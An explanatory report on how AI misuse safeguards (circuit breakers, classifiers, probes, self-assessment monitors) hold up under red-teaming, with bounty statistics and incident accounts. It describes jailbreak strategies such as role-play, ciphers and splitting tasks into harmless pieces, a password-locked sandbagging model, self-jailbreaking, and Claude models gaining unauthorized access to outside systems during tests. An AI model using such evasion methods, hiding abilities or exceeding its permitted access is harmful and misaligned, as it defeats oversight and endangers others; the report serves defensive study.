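An experiment from August 2026 suggests that circuit breakers hide a model's ability to produce harmful output, although Zou and colleagues describe them as removing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* applied rerouting to a model that used a certain ability only when the prompt contained a password, targeting its activations without the password. Several methods, including fine-tuning, then recovered at most 19% of the ability. With the password, though, the model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the original, and removing the adapter undid the rerouting. The ability was still in the weights, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

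At least one developer, Gray Swan AI, has deployed the technique. In the summer of 2024, it offered Cygnet through a chat interface and an API, which connects other companies' software to the model. A triggered circuit breaker ended the conversation in the chat, but API users could continue. Scale AI's testers used the API, and their 70.4% success rate counts only jailbreaks that succeeded before a circuit breaker was triggered. Including later successes would raise the rate to 77.5%, so ending the conversation would have stopped only a small share of the successful jailbreaks.

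Most of the evidence on robustness comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models may represent harm more consistently, which would help circuit breakers, but they may also be better at following a disguised request. Simko and colleagues warn that the most robust version of their method may be hard to scale to models with hundreds of billions of weights. For Llama-3-8B, training it took up to 12 hours on one processor.

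## How have deployed classifiers performed under red-teaming?

Classifiers have made universal jailbreaks rare and slow to find, but skilled teams have kept finding them. In tests of four Anthropic systems, paid red-teamers sent nearly 1.7 million queries and found 21 attacks that worked on most of the test questions. By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested. These results differ partly because the testers had different skills and tools and counted different things.

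### How a bounty measures robustness

Sharma and colleagues recruited their red-teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (paid searches for security flaws). Of 800 applicants, 405 received an invitation, including professors, experienced jailbreakers and keen newcomers. The researchers count 183 participants as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

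Participants all worked on the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the researchers had chosen so as not to spread hazardous information. They aimed to find a single strategy that got all ten answered. The top prize was $15,000, and partial success earned part of it. The researchers told participants how the system was built. For most of the program, participants could also revise a submission once after learning which of their answers had passed.

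Red-teamers' answers are graded against those of a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. A language model turns the key facts in the helpful-only model's answers to each question into a rubric, and a grader counts how many of those facts appear in the red-teamer's answer. The answer passes if it scores at least half the helpful-only model's average score.

Suppose the bakery tested its chatbot this way, using a 12-point rubric for the lemon cake. An unguarded chatbot scores 8 on average, so the pass mark is 4. An answer that gives the flour, sugar, oven temperature and baking time would pass, even if it left out the lemons.

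Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much time people spent on red-teaming. They divided the usage logs into short periods of equal length and counted those in which a person used the system. With five-minute periods, for example, someone active in 12 of them would be credited with an hour. They then adjusted the totals using the hours that participants reported in a survey, which gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is the cautious, lower end of that range, though participants may have overstated their hours.

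Cunningham and colleagues mainly count discoveries per thousand queries. They exclude queries from anyone whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since those people might not have been red-teaming. Queries are easier to count than hours, but neither measures effort consistently. A specialist gets more done in an hour than a beginner, and an automated tool can send thousands of queries that are small variations of one idea.

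### What makes a jailbreak universal?

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. They add that such a jailbreak in effect turns the model into one without safeguards, which is a different standard. For example, an attack that gets seven of ten questions answered at half the usual detail works on most questions, but it yields only 35% of the detail an unguarded model would give (0.7 × 0.5).

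To win the bounty's full prize, an attack had to answer all ten questions, but it needed only half the unguarded model's score for detail. Cunningham and colleagues kept a similar test with eight questions and added a category, "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that fall short of it but still answer at least six questions at half detail.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 uses "universal jailbreak" for one that unblocks most or all offensive cyber tasks at once, and "task-specific jailbreak" for one that unblocks a single task. The distinction matters less for hacking than for chemical weapons, where a beginner needs help with many steps, because a criminal who gets one working exploit for widely used software may not need anything else.

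A draft severity scale from Anthropic allows for this by making universality one of four scores. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if a narrow jailbreak revealed a severe flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. An attack that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets 0 overall, however many tasks it unblocks.

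### The prototype and the public challenge

The first bounty tested a prototype classifier system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers submitted 113 reports. None got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives, though nine got more than six answered. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report got more than five answered, and the best red-teamer reached six by combining several reports.

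A bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm made one report look like a universal jailbreak at first. Tests have to include both the classifier and the software around it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in either.

The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of real traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing more requests makes a system harder to break, so the bounty showed that classifiers could resist a large group of motivated people, but not that they could do so while remaining usable.

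The researchers replayed a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts against different versions of the system to find out which parts had stopped attacks.

| Version | Share of replayed prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

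Refusal training made little difference, while the two classifiers cut the remaining successful attacks by a factor of about 28. An improved version did even better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.74% of real traffic. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so nobody had yet tried to break the improved version.

Only 16% of the prompts worked when replayed on a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer matched the rubric. Many of the strongest reports had either reworded a question until it sounded harmless or drawn out a very long answer that collected points for its length. The researchers conclude that these red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers. They have an interest in that conclusion, but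 the replay results support it.

They also argue that partial protection greatly lowers an attacker's chance of completing a long project. In an illustrative model, building a weapon takes *N* steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, equal to the best red-teamer's success rate. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then 0.6 to the power *N*, or 0.6% for ten steps. Partial information about the other steps would improve the attacker's odds. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but in the bounty the easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. An attacker might therefore get most of the steps easily and could look elsewhere for the one or two that remain.

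In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 passed at least one level, and together they spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second needed changes for some questions and part of the answer supplied for the last one. The most successful strategies included role-play, ciphers, and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

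The numbers are too small to show that the public challenge reversed the first result. If an event hasn't happened in *n* hours, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one every 1,600 hours. Participants in the public challenge found one in 3,700 hours, or two if the borderline case counts. Both rates are below that limit, so the two systems could be equally robust.

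The public challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told entrants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them against the attacks those users had found. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but correcting these errors would have changed the outcome for only 0.26%.

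### Twenty-one discoveries in four systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on the original design, which had separate prompt and answer classifiers, and on the three designs that followed. The top prize was now between $25,000 and $35,000. The times in the last column are the red-teamers' own estimates. An attack is "universal" if it got answers to all eight questions at half detail.

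| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Time to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
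| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 33 hours on average |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 30 hours |

The rates fall from top to bottom, and the researchers describe the last system as the most robust they evaluated. They don't discuss how much of the fall could be luck. The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If a test produces *μ* discoveries on average, the probability of exactly *k* is

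*P*(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ · e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

The last row reports a single discovery in 198,000 queries. The upper limit is the average number of discoveries at which a test would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time. That average is 5.57, because e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57) = 0.025. This equals 28.1 discoveries per million queries, so the result can't exclude a rate well above the 18.7 per million measured for the original system.

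By the same formula, if the probe-based system were only as robust as the text-classifier cascade, red-teamers would make 1.74 discoveries on average in 198,000 queries, and they would make one or none 48% of the time. The data therefore provide almost no evidence that either system is more robust than the other.

The evidence of an improvement over the original system is somewhat better but still weak. At the original system's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and they would find one or none 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty about the original rate raises that probability to 15%. If the bounty had run three times as long and testers had found three vulnerabilities in 594,000 queries, the probability would have been about 2%, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real difference.

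The three newer systems all have a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. Combined, they had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If they were no more robust than the original system, a split at least this favorable would happen about 4.5% of the time. This is fair evidence that the newer designs are more robust, and the best estimate is that they more than halved the rate of discovery. The combined result can't be used to tell which of the three is best.

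Even these figures overstate the certainty, because a red-teamer who has found one good attack may soon find a related one, so discoveries aren't independent. The test also changed. For the cascade and the probe-based system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers practice questions with their rubrics, which should have made attacks easier to develop. They also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have led people to submit fewer of them. These changes would shift the counts in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either effect. The guarded models differed too, though the researchers doubt that this matters much.

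Discovery times are also hard to compare across systems. Red-teamers made only one discovery against the probe-based system, after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is longer than the shortest discovery time for any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take much less time than a single one picked at random, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The times also exclude red-teamers who found nothing. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the probe-based system, nearly 60 times as long as the successful attack took.

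In the bounty for the cascade, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This footnote may matter more than any of the counts above, because a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak gives limited reassurance about what a well-equipped team could find.

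### What a disguise costs the attacker

Getting past a classifier is less useful if the attack makes the model's answers worse. As described earlier, two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored 49.2 points above guessing without an attack, 7.3 points above under one attack (15% of the original margin), and 24 points above under the other (49%).

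A model that performs barely above chance is unreliable for difficult tasks. This provides some extra protection that counts of successful attacks may not reflect. Rubric grading captures part of this effect because garbled facts earn no points, but an answer can contain half the right facts and still have a serious mistake in the rest.

A developer can't rely on this protection, though, because one of the two attacks preserved more than three times as much of the model's ability as the other. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only when read with the prompt, so how much ability such a disguise would preserve is unknown. GPQA also tests reasoning, so a model might lose less ability when reproducing a procedure it knows well.

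### What official testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute has a team that works almost entirely on testing safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, uses the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak as a rough measure of safeguard strength. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, and over seven hours for another model released six months later. By the time of the talk, the institute had also found attacks on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and had helped both companies fix the vulnerabilities.

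The times also varied by subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the latest models took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the progress more to deliberate investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, than to smarter models. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's GPQA score explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

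The institute's seven hours and the thousands of hours reported for Anthropic's bounties measure different things. The institute's figure is the time a practiced team takes to succeed, using methods it has built up over two years. A bounty's total also includes the hours spent by people who never succeed. The closer comparison is with the discovery times in Anthropic's bounties, which were around 30 hours for many of the attacks, only a few times longer than the institute's.

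In February 2026, the institute reported an automated attack that succeeded against constitutional classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, and it advised developers to monitor for attacks across many interactions. A developer would learn little about such a threat from a bounty that allows only manual attempts.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers against several kinds of misuse. Most of the published red-teaming concerns the cyber safeguards, which use a probe and then a text classifier, a setup similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic says it wanted the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable.

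The test tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
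|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, and about five on another technique | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, nothing universal |
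| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 published jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single questions |

Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, failed to get any of their tasks completed. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on ransomware and found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation as well as to risky keywords.

Anthropic said at launch that a public external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to a statement quoted by ITPro. The testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same text classifier as Fable 5. Its probe was trained on the same data as Fable 5's, but on a different model's activations. The result is therefore relevant to Fable 5, but Fable 5's probe might have different weak points.

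A thousand hours is also a fairly short test. If universal jailbreaks of these safeguards were as easy to find as in the 2025 public challenge, at one per 3,700 hours, participants would still find none in a thousand hours about 76% of the time. Anthropic also points out that participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Real attackers might be able to do both.

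The UK institute's findings are the most informative, because its team had the launch version and used both automated and manual methods. Within hours, the team had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim, and testing was still going on when Fable 5 came out. It warned against treating these times as a measure of robustness, because the team first had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

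The institute's quick success with single questions is compatible with the unnamed partner's result because the two used different attacks. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which Anthropic could have prepared for, while the institute developed its own. A safeguard that performs very well against every published attack can still fail against a new one within a day.

Anthropic also built an automated red-teamer from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It can split a task into harmless-looking pieces, return to an earlier point after a block, and continue for up to 400 turns. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is the clearest sign of improvement because Anthropic used the same attacker against all three. However, the attacker was weaker than its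 target, and Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in a browser engine. In ordinary runs without a jailbreak, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, which leaves open how much the model had already done by then.

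Claims of jailbreaks began soon after launch. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic, replying to a researcher who had published examples, said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. On June 30, after the Amazon report, Anthropic said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. It also said, without giving numbers, that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

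In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If the phrase refers to the top level of its draft scale, this claim is weaker than saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find, and that its discoverer kept confidential, would score 0 for discoverability, which would lower its total score, so it might not count as critical.

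According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which the company offers only to vetted organizations. A universal jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5.2's added safeguards would therefore give an attacker much the same capabilities without any vetting.

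## Does the persona still affect these safeguards, and what do they miss?

A persona can still affect all of these safeguards. It changes the wording that a text classifier receives and can shift the activations that a probe measures. It can affect a circuit breaker because the circuit breaker is part of the same model that plays the persona. The safeguards also miss some harm for reasons unrelated to persona, often because the exchange they check doesn't contain the information that makes it harmful.

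### How well each safeguard ignores the persona

To test a detector for persona independence, a developer would keep the harmful content the same, change only the character and leave the threshold alone. The result would be

persona gap = miss rate with the persona − miss rate without it

A detector that ignores persona has a gap of zero. It should also have the same false positive rate on harmless role-play as on other harmless requests, because a detector that blocks all role-play involving villains would have a small gap but wrongly block harmless fiction. Most of the tests described so far change the request along with the character, or average over many kinds of jailbreak, so they give only indirect evidence about the gap.

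A separate text classifier doesn't take on the chatbot's persona, so a persona can affect it only through the text it reads. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on role-play and translated versions of each example, but the attack success rate they reported is an average over many techniques, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers handled role-play or any single language. Role-play was still among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's public challenge, so this training evidently doesn't stop all such attacks.

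Fiction may be harder for probes. When Google DeepMind's researchers rewrote harmful cyber requests as narratives, their probe missed about twice as many as a language model that read the text. The formula for a linear probe suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a persona adds *a* units of some direction *v* to the activations *ψ*. The logit *z* then becomes

*W* · (*ψ* + *av*) + *b* = *z* + *a*(*W* · *v*)

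If *W* · *v* is −0.5 and *a* is 6, a harmful token's logit drops from 2 to −1, and the predicted probability of harm falls from 0.88 to 0.27. If *W* is at right angles to *v*, the persona does not change the logit. A developer could bring *W* closer to a right angle with *v* by training the probe on harmful and harmless examples in the same persona. Real personas probably do more than add a single direction, so this training may not remove the whole effect.

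The probe's position in the text also matters. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the signs of harm they measured under role-play faded where the answer begins, so a probe on the request may work better under role-play than one on the answer's first words. Comparable evidence on how probes perform across languages is hard to find.

The disruption caused by circuit breakers carried over to the translations that Simko and colleagues tested, but it was weaker. Circuit breakers also stopped most human-written jailbreaks, which often use role-play. They gave less protection when the user built up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation. A long role-play could have a similar effect because it also supplies a lot of context.

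### A model that judges its own conversations

Anthropic also uses a safeguard that is much more exposed to persona, because the model that held the conversation also judges it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe the method, which has been running since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the software appends a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then records:

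- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason

The user doesn't see this exchange, and the software leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

Self-assessment needs little computation because the server has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results. The model only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation again. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic, according to a Chinese summary of the research, AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

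Claude first learned to reproduce assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had applied the full safety rules to conversations. The training loss covered only the assessment, so Claude didn't also learn to imitate the harmful conversation before it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for, among other things, identifying violations, naming the right category and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

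At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is a language model working from written instructions. Misses are counted against its flags, so harm that both models overlook isn't included. In a comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

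### Can a misled model report on itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that self-assessment is circular. If a persona has persuaded Claude that a request is acceptable, the same model may reach the same conclusion when it assesses the conversation. Small moderation models understand less, but they haven't been influenced by the prompt or persona that persuaded the main model.

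At least sometimes, the persona doesn't affect these safeguards. 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) includes an example that Anthropic published. A user who claimed to be preparing a security exercise asked for a program, then for additions that turned it into ransomware, and Claude wrote it all. In the hidden assessment, Claude classified the conversation as ransomware, gave it the highest priority and recorded that it had not refused.

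This fits the evidence that role-play can weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing while leaving much of the detection intact. In the assessment, Claude answers a different question from the user's, one it was separately trained to answer. The assessment could therefore reveal that the model detected harm even when the persona kept it from refusing.

*Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a paper on "self-jailbreaking". After training on mathematics or code, several open models that reason in writing before they answer began to invent innocent explanations for harmful requests, such as assuming that a would-be thief was a security professional. They then appeared to perceive the requests as less harmful. A self-assessment made after such reasoning could rely on the same false explanation. A small amount of safety training prevented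 the self-jailbreaking in those models.

The published figures don't compare self-assessment in and out of a persona. When the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. AI寒武纪 says the drop was small because a blocked attacker learns which message was caught and can reword it. Misled assessments could also have contributed, and these rates don't distinguish between the causes.

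Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment for offline monitoring, which looks for misuse without interrupting the conversation. This gives attackers no signal to learn from, but they still get the answer. According to AI寒武纪, Claude may also share the blind spots of the stronger model it learned from, and a model that deceives users in its answers could also lie in its assessments. A misled model might still report honestly when asked directly, but a deceptive one would have a reason not to. Both limits are reasons to keep a separate classifier as well.

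### Harm outside the written rules

Fable 5's cyber classifiers, like the chemical-weapons classifiers, have a narrow scope. According to Anthropic, they don't cover scams that involve no malware, or most cryptocurrency theft, though separate classifiers cover some of the topics they leave out. Coverage is also uneven within a subject. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic acknowledged that protection was weaker where a little guidance is enough to do harm, and against approaches to such weapons that it hadn't focused on.

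A broad offline monitor can catch some of what the narrow classifiers leave out. To test this, Anthropic's researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data. Claude still caught these kinds of misuse almost as often, including at least 80% of the fraud. It had presumably learned what fraud was in earlier training and only had to learn how to report it.

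The monitor has also found misuse in real traffic that other tools had missed. AI寒武纪 reports more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer, a case Anthropic referred to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment helped expose a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Such findings can help the developer improve its blocking classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues say this has happened at Anthropic. The first case also shows that when misuse is detected only afterward, a customer can send many harmful requests before anyone steps in.

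### Harmless pieces in separate conversations

Suppose ten people want the bakery's secret recipe, and each asks its chatbot about one detail, such as how much flour a lemon cake needs or how hot the oven should be. An exchange classifier can connect details within a conversation, but here each conversation contains only one. One person with ten accounts could split up the questions the same way.

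Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking samples one at a time has basic limits as a defense for services that let customers fine-tune a model. Much the same reasoning applies to conversations. If each request is one an innocent person might make, a stricter threshold will mainly block innocent people.

The developer can look for patterns across conversations instead. Every night, Anthropic's system groups the self-assessment flags by organization and refers accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. Counting flags makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. If an account has 100 harmless conversations a day and false flags are independent, it gets at least one false flag on 63% of days but five or more on only 0.3%. If ten of the 100 conversations are harmful and the monitor catches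 78% of those, the account gets about nine flags that day. In practice, false flags are not independent. A security company's legitimate work may trigger them repeatedly, so a person still has to review the account.

Counting flags doesn't help when each piece of a harmful task looks too innocent to be flagged. To find these pieces, the developer has to compare the conversations themselves, which it can do only if it still has them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic says the data help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. It promises to use the data only for safety, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

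Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and that they objected. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it presents as offering the same privacy as storing nothing. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the system detects misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The system entered public testing in November, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

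Someone can get around retention by spreading requests over more than 30 days or dividing them between several companies' models. Even within one company, investigators need time to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

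Investigations find serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, fraud and propaganda. Where appropriate, the company shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable was available for less than three months of that period, and the report includes only operations that Anthropic noticed.

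### Actions that depend on facts outside the text

An AI agent can send the same command to a practice system or to a hospital's computers, and only the second is a crime. The text may not show which system is receiving the command.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that accompany released versions, as is normal in such tests, so the incidents weren't failures of those safeguards. But a classifier that accepted the description of the simulation would have been unlikely to flag the models' actions.

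In everyday use, safeguards often lack information about whether the user has permission. A company may hire someone to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that person's requests can look just like an attacker's. With trusted access, the developer gets this information directly by checking who a customer is, then relaxes particular safeguards for that customer. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to vetted security organizations, and at launch it planned a similar program for biology researchers. For self-assessment, an administrator can add a note that a customer has permission to study certain software. Claude then passes work on the listed targets but still flags attacks on others.

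Trusted access moves some of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging for the company's contractors. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. The company acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

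For agents, developers can also restrict what an action can reach, for example by disconnecting a test from the internet. Offline searches can find cases where these restrictions failed, but they miss some. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts first selected 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The signs, such as public internet addresses, were in the transcripts all along, so some "outside" facts leave traces that a monitor can be designed to detect.

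### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights can't make users run its filters or probes. It also can't see their conversations, so it can't monitor them, close an account or keep records for 30 days. People who use the model through a hosting company's website may still face some safeguards, but only if the host installs them.

The remaining protection is in the weights, and it can be very weak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. Training the model with circuit breakers may make its safeguards harder to bypass, but someone with the weights can undo that training.

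Developers can also filter the training data, removing specialized material, such as technical documents on making biological weapons, before training begins. Filtering aims to keep the model from learning this material at all, whereas refusal training teaches it to withhold what it knows. Filtering depends less on the persona than any detector does, because no persona can recite a procedure the model never learned.

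Someone who has the documents that filtering removed can put them in the prompt or use them for further training, and a capable model may work out some of the content from ordinary science. Filtering also suits weapons research better than software attacks. Weapons research includes specialized documents that a developer can leave out with fairly little loss to the model's other abilities, while the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

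### Unlimited attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for chemical weapons were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows the formula's results for both models.

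| Attempts | At 1.4% per attempt | At 5.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

Actual attempts aren't independent. Repeating a failed idea may never work, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the table indicates. Still, cutting the success rate per attempt to a quarter only means an attacker needs about four times as many attempts.

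Software can make those attempts quickly. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and tested it against three generations of classifiers, using the same eight questions it had given human participants in its biological-weapons bounties. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

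Closing accounts can limit retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time, a monitor flags 78% of attempts, and the developer closes an account at the third flag. An account then lasts about four attempts on average and has about a 5% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs around 19 accounts to succeed once. The 78% comes from the self-assessment results and would probably be lower against an attacker trying to avoid flags. Refused attempts can also count toward the three flags, because Claude reports conversations in which it refused.

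This works only if the developer acts quickly. If the developer reviews activity only once a night, an automated attacker could make thousands of attempts before anyone closed the account, so the developer would also need to limit how fast a new account can send requests. Identity checks can make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

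An attacker can also take the same request to another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If the models that are cheaper to jailbreak are capable enough for the task, stronger safeguards on other models do little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch.

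## Where is the blocking line drawn, and what does it cost legitimate users?

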